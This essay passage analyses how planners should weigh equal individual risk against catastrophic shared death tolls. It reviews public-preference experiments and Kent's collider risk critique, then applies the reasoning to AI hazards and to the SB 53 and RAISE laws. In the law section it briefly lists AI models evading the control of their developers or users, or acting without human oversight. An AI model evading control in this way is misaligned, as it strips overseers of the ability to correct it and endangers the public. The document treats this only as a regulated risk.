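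If *N* people each face a risk *p*, the variance of the death toll is *Np*(1 − *p*) when their deaths are independent and *N*²*p*(1 − *p*) when they all live or die together. The second variance is *N* times as large. The table shows the results for a million people who each face a risk of one in a thousand, so 1,000 deaths are expected in both cases.

| Link between deaths | Variance of deaths | Standard deviation |
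|---|---|---|
| A lottery picks exactly 1,000 victims | 0 | 0 |
| Independent deaths | 999 | 32 |
| Correlation of 0.001 between every two people | about 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| One event kills everyone or no one | 999,000,000 | 31,607 |

The most unequal way to share 1,000 expected deaths is for 1,000 particular people to be certain to die and everyone else to face no risk. The variance in the number of deaths is then zero. Giving everyone an equal, independent risk instead raises the variance by 999, the largest increase Keeney's effect can produce in this population. A correlation of 0.001 between every two people's deaths adds about a thousand times that amount. This correlation would be hard to notice between any two people, because one person's death would raise the other's risk only from one in a thousand to about two in a thousand.

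The last row is still possible only because the risk is shared. If only 1,000 people are exposed, no more than 1,000 can die, however closely their deaths are linked. If everyone is exposed, the size of the worst disaster depends on whether anything could kill them all at once.

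## What people chose when asked to trade equal risk against multiple deaths

Since the early 1980s, researchers have also asked members of the public how much a planner should care about equal risks and about large death tolls. They began with surveys about deaths and later ran experiments with money, years of life and weeks of illness. The most useful questions offer options with the same expected loss that differ only in how the risk is divided among people or in how many people lose together.

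### One certain death or a small risk for everyone

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people whether they preferred the certain death of one unidentified person among *N* people or an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each of them, the two options Keeney had compared. The answers suggested that most people preferred the certain death, and so were catastrophe-averse, at least for this kind of choice.

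The question is a poor test of risk equity, however, because an unidentified victim is like one chosen by lot. A respondent who cares about equal chances can choose the certain death without giving up any equality. Still, the majority rejected gambling on the number of deaths, although Keeney's theorem implies that anyone who wants equal risks is willing to do so.

Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, came closer to Keeney's conflict by asking university students to choose between one of ten rescuers dying for certain and each of the ten facing a 10% risk of death. The students preferred to spread the risk. If the ten risks are independent, that choice carries a 26% chance of two or more deaths.

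In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) interpret the students' answer as a dislike of unequal chances that outweighs their dislike of risk to the group. This interpretation makes sense only if the rescuer who would die is known in advance. In that case the two surveys' results are consistent, because a planner who scores deaths and equal chances separately can prefer one certain death to independent risks when nobody knows who will die, but prefer independent risks when the person who would die is known.

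### Equal chances at no cost in lives

The simplest test of whether people value equal chances is Diamond's choice between choosing the victim directly and drawing lots. Attema and colleagues gave 146 students and recent graduates in Rotterdam a hypothetical version, involving two groups of people alike in age and health. In one question, participants could have the first group live for 40 years and the second for 30, or let a coin toss decide which group got the shorter lives. Across three such questions, participants chose the coin toss 82% of the time.

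If participants had been indifferent, as Keeney's planner is, they should have chosen the coin only about half the time. Attema and colleagues also found no significant link between a person's dislike of unequal chances and their attitude to risk. This is evidence against any model that represents both with one curve, and for scoring fairness separately.

Rohde and Rohde (2015), in *Managing social risks*, found a smaller majority for equal chances with real money. Fifty-five undergraduates, almost all studying economics, chose how to pay the ten other people in their session. In the basic version, five would get €10 and five would get €5. Participants could have the five winners picked at random or give the larger prize to those whose student numbers had the lowest sum of digits. They chose the random draw 68% of the time.

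That result is relevant to the dispute about hidden facts, such as an undetected gene. Student numbers had already determined the winners, but the ten recipients did not know how their numbers compared with the others', so as far as they knew, their chances were similar under both methods. A planner who defines chances by what people know therefore has little reason to prefer the random draw, but a planner who counts only objective chances does have a reason.

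Neither experiment shows how much extra loss people would accept for equal chances. In both questions, the fairer option had the same total loss as the alternative, so a slight preference for fairness was enough to decide the choice.

### Losing together, separately or by lot

Rohde and Rohde also varied how closely the recipients' prizes were linked. Besides using the two methods above, participants could give each recipient a separate lottery with an even chance of €10 or €5, or hold a single lottery that gave everyone the same prize. The four methods match the named victim, the drawn lot, the two coins and the one coin, with the smaller prize in place of death. The standard deviation of the total payout is zero for the first two methods, €7.91 for separate lotteries and €25 for the shared one.

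At the end of each session, the experimenters picked one participant at random and paid the other ten according to one of that person's choices. The selected participant earned €7.50 regardless of the choice. The table combines this version with two others that used different odds and prizes.

| First option | Second option | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Selection by student number | 68% |
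| Separate lotteries | Random draw | 73% |
| Separate lotteries | Selection by student number | 77% |
| Separate lotteries | One shared lottery | 58% |
| One shared lottery | Random draw | 61% |
| One shared lottery | Selection by student number | 64% |

The majority ranking puts separate lotteries first, then the shared lottery, then the random draw, and selection by student number last. A planner with either a concave or a convex utility function would not put separate lotteries first. The concave planner would prefer the random draw, because it makes the total number of deaths certain, and the convex planner would prefer the shared lottery, because it makes that number vary as much as possible.

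A mixture of the two kinds of planner cannot explain the ranking either. Each kind would prefer separate lotteries to one of these alternatives but not to the other, so the shares choosing separate lotteries in the two comparisons would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 131%. The choices fit the attitude that Linnerooth-Buyer found easier to defend, in which people want each person's fate decided separately.

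Rohde and Rohde suggest that participants may also have wanted to leave the result to chance so they would feel less responsible for it. This could explain why they disliked guaranteeing that half the group would get the smaller prize, but not why they preferred ten lotteries to one.

Their regression suggests, more strangely, that participants like both unequal outcomes and risk to the group as a whole. When the regression includes only the measure of unequal outcomes, participants appear to dislike inequality. The two measures are hard to separate because, among the three methods that give equal chances, less inequality always comes with more risk to the group. If Rohde and Rohde had used variances instead of standard deviations, any reduction in one measure would have exactly matched an increase in the other. The estimates therefore deserve less weight than participants' choices.

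The experiment is also a limited guide to public safety. The prizes were small gains, participants couldn't say they were indifferent, and a sizeable minority consistently went against the majority on some questions. Rohde and Rohde nevertheless infer that people would prefer a vaccine that partly protects everyone to one that fully protects some people and does nothing for the rest. But a partly effective vaccine resembles separate lotteries only if it fails independently in different people. If a new strain could make it fail in everyone at once, it would be closer to the less popular shared lottery.

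Keller and Sarin had asked students about a shared fate when lives were at stake. Miners are trapped in two separate places, and rescuers can either save the 50 in one place, chosen at random, or try to reach both places, with an even chance of losing everyone. Most of the students chose to try for both, which is like preferring the one coin to the drawn lot. But in this scenario, unlike in the coin toss, saving one group for certain means abandoning the other. Some students may have been refusing to give up on anyone, without valuing a common fate in itself.

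Participants in the life-years experiment were strongly divided over the same choice. A coin toss could decide which of two groups would live for 30 years and which for 40, or it could give both groups 30 years or both 40. About 53% of choices were for the first option, which is not significantly different from an even split, but many participants consistently favoured one option or the other.

A survey of the Spanish public found more dislike of a shared fate. Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019), in *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, used 414 home interviews carried out in and around Madrid and Barcelona in 2012. They asked people to imagine a community of 1,000 in which everyone would be seriously ill for two weeks during the next year. Respondents compared this with two alternatives:

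- 500 people, chosen at random, would be ill for longer and the others would stay well.
- There was an even chance that all 1,000 would be ill for longer, and otherwise nobody would be ill.

The longer illness lasted three, four, five or six weeks, and at four weeks the average loss was the same as in the baseline. When only half the community would fall ill, about 44% of respondents disliked the inequality and 46% liked it. When the whole community shared the risk, a majority disliked sharing it. When the losses were of income instead of health, the pattern reversed, and people minded unequal outcomes more than a shared risk.

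In their health study, Abásolo and Tsuchiya ruled out one common reason for fearing disasters. They told respondents that the illnesses would fall in different weeks, so a large part of the community would never be ill at once, and that everyone would recover fully. Respondents who understood this had no reason to worry about overwhelmed hospitals or the end of a community. Their answers suggest that some people dislike a shared risk for its own sake, although the illness was not fatal.

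Abásolo and Tsuchiya think the contrast with the miners may come from how each survey presented the options. Keller and Sarin's students compared the unequal outcome directly with the shared risk, which may have made the inequality more noticeable, especially when it meant that some people lived and others died. The Spanish respondents compared each option with the same baseline. But presentation can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the life-years experiment also compared the options directly and split almost evenly.

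Rheinberger and Treich reviewed such studies more broadly and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. The evidence against it includes attitudes that would lead to different policies. Someone who would try to reach both mines wants the miners to share a fate, while someone who chooses separate lotteries wants to prevent that. A planner who concluded from the review that the public doesn't mind mass-fatality disasters would be wrong about the second person.

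### Judging what is fair and choosing what to do

People can also consider one policy fairer and choose another. Keller and Sarin found that judgements of fairness depended on whether chances and outcomes were equal and on how benefits were distributed. They proposed that people may accept unequal risks when those at higher risk receive enough in return. A planner who asks only about risks could therefore mistake an arrangement that people accept for an unjust one, or the reverse.

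Bian and Keller (1999), in *Chinese and Americans Agree on What Is Fair*, surveyed Chinese students and junior professionals and compared their answers with those of Keller and Sarin's American respondents. The two nationalities had similar views about which policies were fair, but only the Americans' choices matched those views. Middle-aged Chinese professionals differed more from the Americans than young management students did, which Bian and Keller attribute to stronger Western influence on the young. The two Chinese groups also differed in occupation, so the comparison is only weak evidence for that explanation. The study does show that asking people which policy is fairest may not reveal which one they want.

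People's choices can also depend on whether they choose before or after the uncertainty is resolved. In an experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, the most common pattern was to choose the option with fair chances beforehand, then switch to the option with fairer outcomes afterwards. With Ann and Bob, this would mean approving a fair lottery in advance and wanting to help the loser once the result is known.

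Participants who switched did not follow Epstein and Segal's advice to let the first result stand. Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations. People may care only about consequences and be inconsistent over time, or they may also care about something else, in which case switching need not be inconsistent. Either way, a planner who surveyed people before and after an event could get opposite answers about what to do.

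### Whether these answers could settle what planners ought to do

The economist James Konow, whom Attema and colleagues cite, argues that any normative theory meant to guide the allocation of resources needs to take account of what members of society value. Surveys can also test some of the assumptions behind the rival theories. Harsanyi's case for counting only expected deaths, for example, assumes that each person cares only about their own survival. Sarin's model needs weights, and a public official who sets them without asking anyone is using their own values instead of the public's.

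The opposing argument is that a majority can be wrong. If most people preferred condemning Ann to tossing a coin, their preference wouldn't make that choice fair to her. Ex ante contractualists ask whether a policy can be justified to each person it affects, so they give no special authority to a vote among people who bear none of the risk. Fleurbaey could say that a preference for a lottery reflects ignorance of who will lose, and surveying more people who are equally ignorant wouldn't answer that objection.

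Impartial outsiders may also choose differently from the people affected. Rohde and Rohde contrast their result with a 2003 study by Kroll and Davidovitz, in which eight-year-olds decided how to allocate prizes of sweets among themselves and preferred one common lottery to separate ones. The study is weak evidence about how adults facing death would choose, but the children, unlike Rohde and Rohde's participants, were choosing for themselves.

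Surveys are most useful to a planner who already accepts that public values should set the weights. Respondents preferred a lottery to a named victim whether the stakes were money or years of life, and drawing lots causes no extra deaths, so such a planner has good reason to do it. But the students who considered the miners and the Spanish respondents who considered illness disagreed about whether people should share a common fate. To set a safety budget, the planner would also need to know how many extra expected deaths people would accept to avoid a disaster, and a simple majority for one option doesn't show that.

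## Harms from AI that would fall on everyone at once

The questions about miners and illness involved groups of up to a thousand people. Some lawmakers worry that artificial intelligence could endanger far more. In September 2025, California passed a law on the most advanced AI systems that mentions concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

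The simplest case is an AI system that would kill either everyone or no one. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise harms nobody. Everyone already faces the same risk, so transferring risk between people could not make it more equal, and Keeney's conflict does not arise.

A contrasting case is 8 billion separate hazards, such as a machine in each person's home that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing its owner and no one else.

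| | One shared hazard | 8 billion separate hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths a year | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies in a given year | 0.999999 | practically 0 |
| Standard deviation of deaths | 8 million | 89 |

A cap on individual risk treats the two hazards alike, because both sit exactly at the Irish regulator's limit of one in a million for a new chemical plant. An ex ante contractualist also sees no difference, because each person has the same small complaint against either hazard. Nor does a cost-benefit analyst who values a statistical life at $8 million, and who would pay up to $64 billion a year to remove either one.

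Catastrophe-averse planners consider the shared hazard the worst possible way to distribute 8,000 expected deaths, while planners who want equal outcomes consider it the fairest, because either everyone dies or no one does.

### How much worse a shared death could be

Let *d* deaths again do *d*^γ units of harm. With *N* people who each face a risk *p*, the shared hazard does *pN*^γ units of harm on average. The death toll from the separate hazards is always close to *pN*, so they do about (*pN*)^γ. Dividing the first by the second gives

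*p*^(1 − γ)

Population size cancels out if the expected number of deaths is large. With *p* at one in a million and γ at 1.5, the shared hazard is 1,000 times as bad as the separate ones.

Every increase of 0.1 in γ multiplies this figure by about four. A planner could learn something about γ by asking people to choose between accidents that kill 12 and accidents that kill 120. But a death in the larger accident counts for 1.3 times as much as one in the smaller if γ is 1.1, and 3.2 times as much if γ is 1.5. It might be hard to tell these two values of γ apart with a survey. For the shared hazard, they give multipliers of 4 and 1,000.

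The multiplier also depends on which deaths the planner counts. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If the planner adds the deaths from AI to that total before applying the exponent, 8,000 extra deaths fall on an already steep part of the curve, and the gap shrinks.

| Exponent γ | Shared hazard compared with separate hazards, counting only deaths from AI | The same, counting all deaths that year |
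|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 67 |

Catastrophe aversion alone doesn't determine which column is right. A harm function in which each death does 1% more harm than the last avoids the problem, but a planner using it would let all but about 1,400 of the world's people die for certain to remove a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies.

Planners who care about equal outcomes have a similar problem in the opposite direction. Under the square-root version of Fleurbaey's rule, the shared hazard is half as bad as the separate hazards, because it lowers the expected score by one in a million instead of two in a million. But a planner who looks only at the worst-off person in each outcome would call the shared hazard a millionth as bad, because the separate hazards are almost certain to kill somebody.

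The argument that a shared death is fair also assumes that we should compare people only by whether they survive the year. If everyone died tomorrow, a newborn would have lived for a day and someone else for ninety years. A planner who compares whole lives would find that outcome very unequal.

The most trustworthy figure is therefore the unadjusted 8,000 expected deaths a year. A planner who thinks deaths in a shared disaster are worse than separate deaths can reasonably increase it, but a multiplier that could be 4 or 1,000 should not determine how much to spend on prevention.

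### The precedent of the particle collider

Physicists had a similar argument before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles of strange matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei, grow and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. One reasoned from the survival of the Moon and the other from the observed rate of exploding stars.

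The second group concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million, and called this limit safe and stringent. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He multiplied the limit by the 6 billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

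The figure of 120 expected deaths from the collider was an upper limit. The true risk could be zero, because the limits only rule out risks large enough to have left traces in the sky. But Kent argued that if a limit is the only reassurance offered, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the true risk were that high. He thought the authorities would clearly have refused an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Since planners are normally risk-averse, he reasoned, a small chance of killing everyone must be at least as unacceptable when the expected number of deaths is the same.

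A planner who wants equal outcomes would reject the last step. By the square-root rule, the chance of everyone dying is only half as bad as 120 certain deaths. But that is still as bad as 60 certain deaths, and Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten. The ex ante view is a more serious challenge to Kent. He notes that a risk of two in 100 million is comparable to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. On this view, no individual therefore has much of a complaint. To object to the experiment, a contractualist has to add a concern for the total loss of life, as Frick does when many lives are at stake.

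Kent also compared the limits with existing policy. Britain's radiation authority aimed to keep the yearly chance of accidents at nuclear waste sites below one in a million, and he judged that such an accident would typically kill about five people. A disaster that killed everyone would cause the same number of expected deaths if its yearly chance were about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. That limit assumes no catastrophe aversion, and setting γ at 1.5 would tighten it to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

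| Rule | Highest yearly chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Cap on individual risk, as for a new Irish chemical plant | 10⁻⁶ |
| No more likely than extinction by asteroid | 10⁻⁹ |
| No more than one expected death a year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Same expected deaths as the British radiation limit | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Same harm as the British radiation limit, with γ at 1.5 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Same expected deaths as the British radiation limit, counting future lives | 10⁻²² |

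Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories that ran or planned such experiments discussed the second rule, known as the asteroid test. Kent says its rationale is that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks we already face. He objects that an industry killing 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more die naturally. The test also ignores how many new risks there are. If a thousand AI systems each passed it, they could together carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone each year.

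Kent takes more seriously the complaint that he leaves out benefits. He concedes that a cost-benefit analysis might permit higher risks, but points out that this would be an argument that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. An AI system with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would break even on expected deaths if it prevented 8,000 deaths a year, for example through better medicine. With γ at 1.5 and all deaths counted, it would have to prevent about 62,000 a year.

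Such limits are much harder to apply to AI than to colliders. Billions of years of natural experiments can't provide an upper bound on the danger of a new AI system, and Kent doubted even the bounds for colliders because they relied on unproven assumptions about strangelets. A developer who claimed a risk below 10⁻¹⁵ would have to be almost completely sure that the reasoning behind the claim contained no mistake. In practice, a rule that strict would ban any system that could plausibly kill everyone. Kent accepts that strict limits might prevent some experiments, and thinks we should not assume in advance that every interesting one must go ahead.

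### People who would never be born

The functions of the number of deaths all leave out people who would never exist. Kent roughly estimated that there would be 10¹⁷ future lives if about 10 billion people were alive at any time, each lived for 100 years, and the species survived for another billion years. That is ten million times the present population, and it accounts for the last row of the table.

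The result depends almost entirely on giving future lives full weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, all future lives together would count for about as much as the 10 billion people alive at the start, and Kent's factor of ten million would fall to two. He sees no good reason to value a stranger alive today over one born later, and the British radiation guidelines were also meant to give future people at least equal protection. But he admits that it is hard to say who would bear the loss if future people never existed.

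He suggests asking whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone died and the planet remained habitable. A catastrophe-averse planner who counts only deaths can hardly say yes, because with γ at 1.5, killing 99% of people does 98.5% as much harm as killing all of them. Anyone who thinks the deaths of the last 1% matter enormously must be counting something besides deaths, such as future generations or the loss of everything people have made.

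### Trying a system on a few, or saving a few

Sharing risk equally can again conflict with avoiding catastrophe once a planner can expose some people and spare others. The usual way to introduce a dangerous technology is to try it on a small group first, which often creates no such conflict. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that kills all its users, and a trial would reveal the fault. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 if the system is released to a million people at once, but only one if 1,000 people try it first. The testers face the same risk as they would in a full release, and everyone else is safer.

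The choice is harder if careful checks could make the full release safer, but the developer can afford only the checks or the trial. Suppose the checks would cut the chance of a fatal fault to one in a million, so that the full release, like the trial, carries one expected death. Risk equity then favours the release, in which everyone's risk is one in a million, while catastrophe aversion favours the trial, in which only 1,000 people could die.

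If the developer chose the testers by lot from the whole million, each person would have a one-in-a-million risk and at most 1,000 people could die. A compulsory trial would be much harder to defend than a draw for a place in a lifeboat, because there is no need to test the system at all. A lottery among volunteers avoids compulsion, but it equalises risk only among people willing to take it. Trials also reveal only faults that show up on a small scale. A system that became dangerous once it controlled most of a country's power supply could pass every trial with 1,000 users.

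Protecting only some people raises the same issue in reverse. Suppose a government can pay for shelters that would save 80 million people, 1% of the population, if the shared disaster happened. For the same money, it could instead reduce the yearly chance of the disaster by 1%. Either choice would leave 7,920 expected deaths a year.

Risk equity favours reducing the chance of catastrophe over building shelters, because the reduction helps everyone equally. Equality of outcomes favours it too, because shelters would leave 80 million people alive while everyone else died. A catastrophe-averse planner with γ at 1.5 prefers the shelters, but by only 0.5%. Allocating shelter places by lot would give everyone the same risk, which would answer the objection from risk equity but not the one from equality of outcomes.

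Counting the unborn changes the comparison far more than any of these. If 80 million survivors could rebuild, the shelters would preserve nearly all of Kent's future lives, while a 1% cut in the chance of disaster would prevent only 1% of the expected loss. Someone who answers yes to his question should therefore consider the shelters about 100 times as valuable as the cut for protecting future lives.

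### One fault in every car

Equality can also increase the danger when many people switch from different systems to one shared system. Bernard and colleagues give the example of navigation software, which would compensate for differences in driver skill and car safety but could fail in every car on the same day. They add that researchers have made similar observations about banks.

Their example has no figures, so suppose there are 10 million drivers. Half have a yearly risk of death of 1.5 in 10,000 and the other half 0.5 in 10,000, so 1,000 deaths are expected each year. With the software, everyone's risk from ordinary accidents is 0.9 in 10,000. There is also a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a fault that kills one driver in ten. Every driver's total risk is now one in 10,000, and expected deaths are still 1,000.

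The software has made the drivers' risks equal and has also raised the standard deviation of the yearly death toll from 32 to about 10,000, because a million people would die in a year when the software was faulty. The correlation between any two drivers' deaths is only about 0.01, but for two drivers who started with different risks, that is well above the critical correlation of −0.000025.

Most people would accept some danger of this kind if the software saved enough lives. Suppose it prevented every ordinary accident, so that expected deaths fell from 1,000 to 100 a year. A planner who counted only road deaths would still reject it if γ were above 4/3. A government could therefore give up an average of 900 lives a year because of the value it chose for an exponent that is hard to measure.

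The developers can reduce the danger without making drivers' risks unequal. If they installed each update in a randomly chosen 1% of cars first, and could detect a fault before installing it in the rest, the worst toll from a faulty update would be 10,000 instead of a million. They could also have ten teams write separate programs, each for a tenth of the cars. If the programs' faults were independent, the standard deviation of the toll would fall to about 3,200. If the correlation between any two programs' faults were 0.5, it would be about 7,400.

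The same arithmetic applies to hospitals, banks or governments that rely on AI models. Ten products built on one model offer little protection against a fault in that model. Even models from different developers can make the same mistakes if they learn from similar data. A regulator could check for this by giving several models the same tests and comparing their errors. But overlap in common errors may be a poor guide to overlap in rare, fatal ones, so the regulator could not infer the correlation between disasters directly from the results.

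Replacing varied systems with the best single one also has advantages. Patients in a poor district might get diagnoses as good as those in a rich one, and fewer patients might die overall. An ex ante planner would count both as gains and would object to the shared fault only for its effect on each patient's risk. Only a planner who considers how likely each possible death toll is would have a reason to give up some of these gains to keep varied systems.

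### What AI laws count

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026, according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

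- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's equivalent, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill repealed an earlier version and adopted the same test of more than 50 people in a single incident. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

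The threshold of 50 has no special moral significance. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Any per-incident threshold gives some weight to deaths that happen together, since 60 deaths in one incident can meet the definition while 60 incidents with one death each cannot. In that limited sense, both laws fit catastrophe aversion.

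The definition in both laws puts killing 51 people and killing everyone alive in the same category. If a planner used it as a measure of harm, a two-in-a-million chance of killing 51 people would count as worse than a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion. This is no objection to having a threshold, because the laws use it only to decide which risks developers must assess and manage. But it leaves companies to make the hardest comparison, between disasters of different sizes above the threshold. Both laws require large developers to write and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may have several tiers, and a company could give the death of everyone any weight it chose.

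Neither definition sets a minimum probability for a risk to count as "material". A developer could therefore argue that a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone is too small to count, as the physicists argued about the collider's risk. Kent would say that the resulting 8,000 expected deaths a year are plainly material.

The term "single incident" again requires a decision about which deaths to count together. Suppose thousands of clinics use one AI model, and a fault in it leads to 60 deaths in different towns over a year. The deaths have a common cause, but a court might treat them as 60 incidents. They might also not involve any of the three listed behaviours. A planner concerned about the distribution of the death toll would still include them, because a common fault makes very large tolls possible.

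Both laws address smaller harms in one respect, by requiring developers to report certain *critical safety incidents*, which include a loss of control that kills or injures even one person. California allows 15 days for most reports and New York allows 72 hours. The reporting requirement fits the argument of Slovic and colleagues that one death can matter as a warning of more to come.

| Rule | What it limits or identifies | View it fits best |
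|---|---|---|
| Irish cap on individual risk | Each person's yearly chance of death | Fairness of chances |
| Irish test of societal risk | Chance of an accident multiplied by its deaths | Counting expected deaths |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | Catastrophe aversion, up to the threshold |
| Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year | Expected deaths, at the level of radiation policy | Counting expected deaths |

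The definitions in the two AI laws do not depend on who bears the risk. Under these laws, a developer that tested a dangerous system only on its poorest customers would have to assess no more than one that chose testers at random. No rule in the table treats a shared fate as an advantage, as Fleurbaey's rule would.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, Tam reports, while several proposals in Congress for audits, incident reporting and checks before release have yet to become law. In November 2026, California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including safety and security standards (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

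The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors now wants to keep state laws that protect people better than the bill does. If that version passed, someone would have to decide whether a given state law protects people better than the federal one. If one law capped each person's risk and the other limited the chance of many deaths at once, the answer would depend on which aim took priority.
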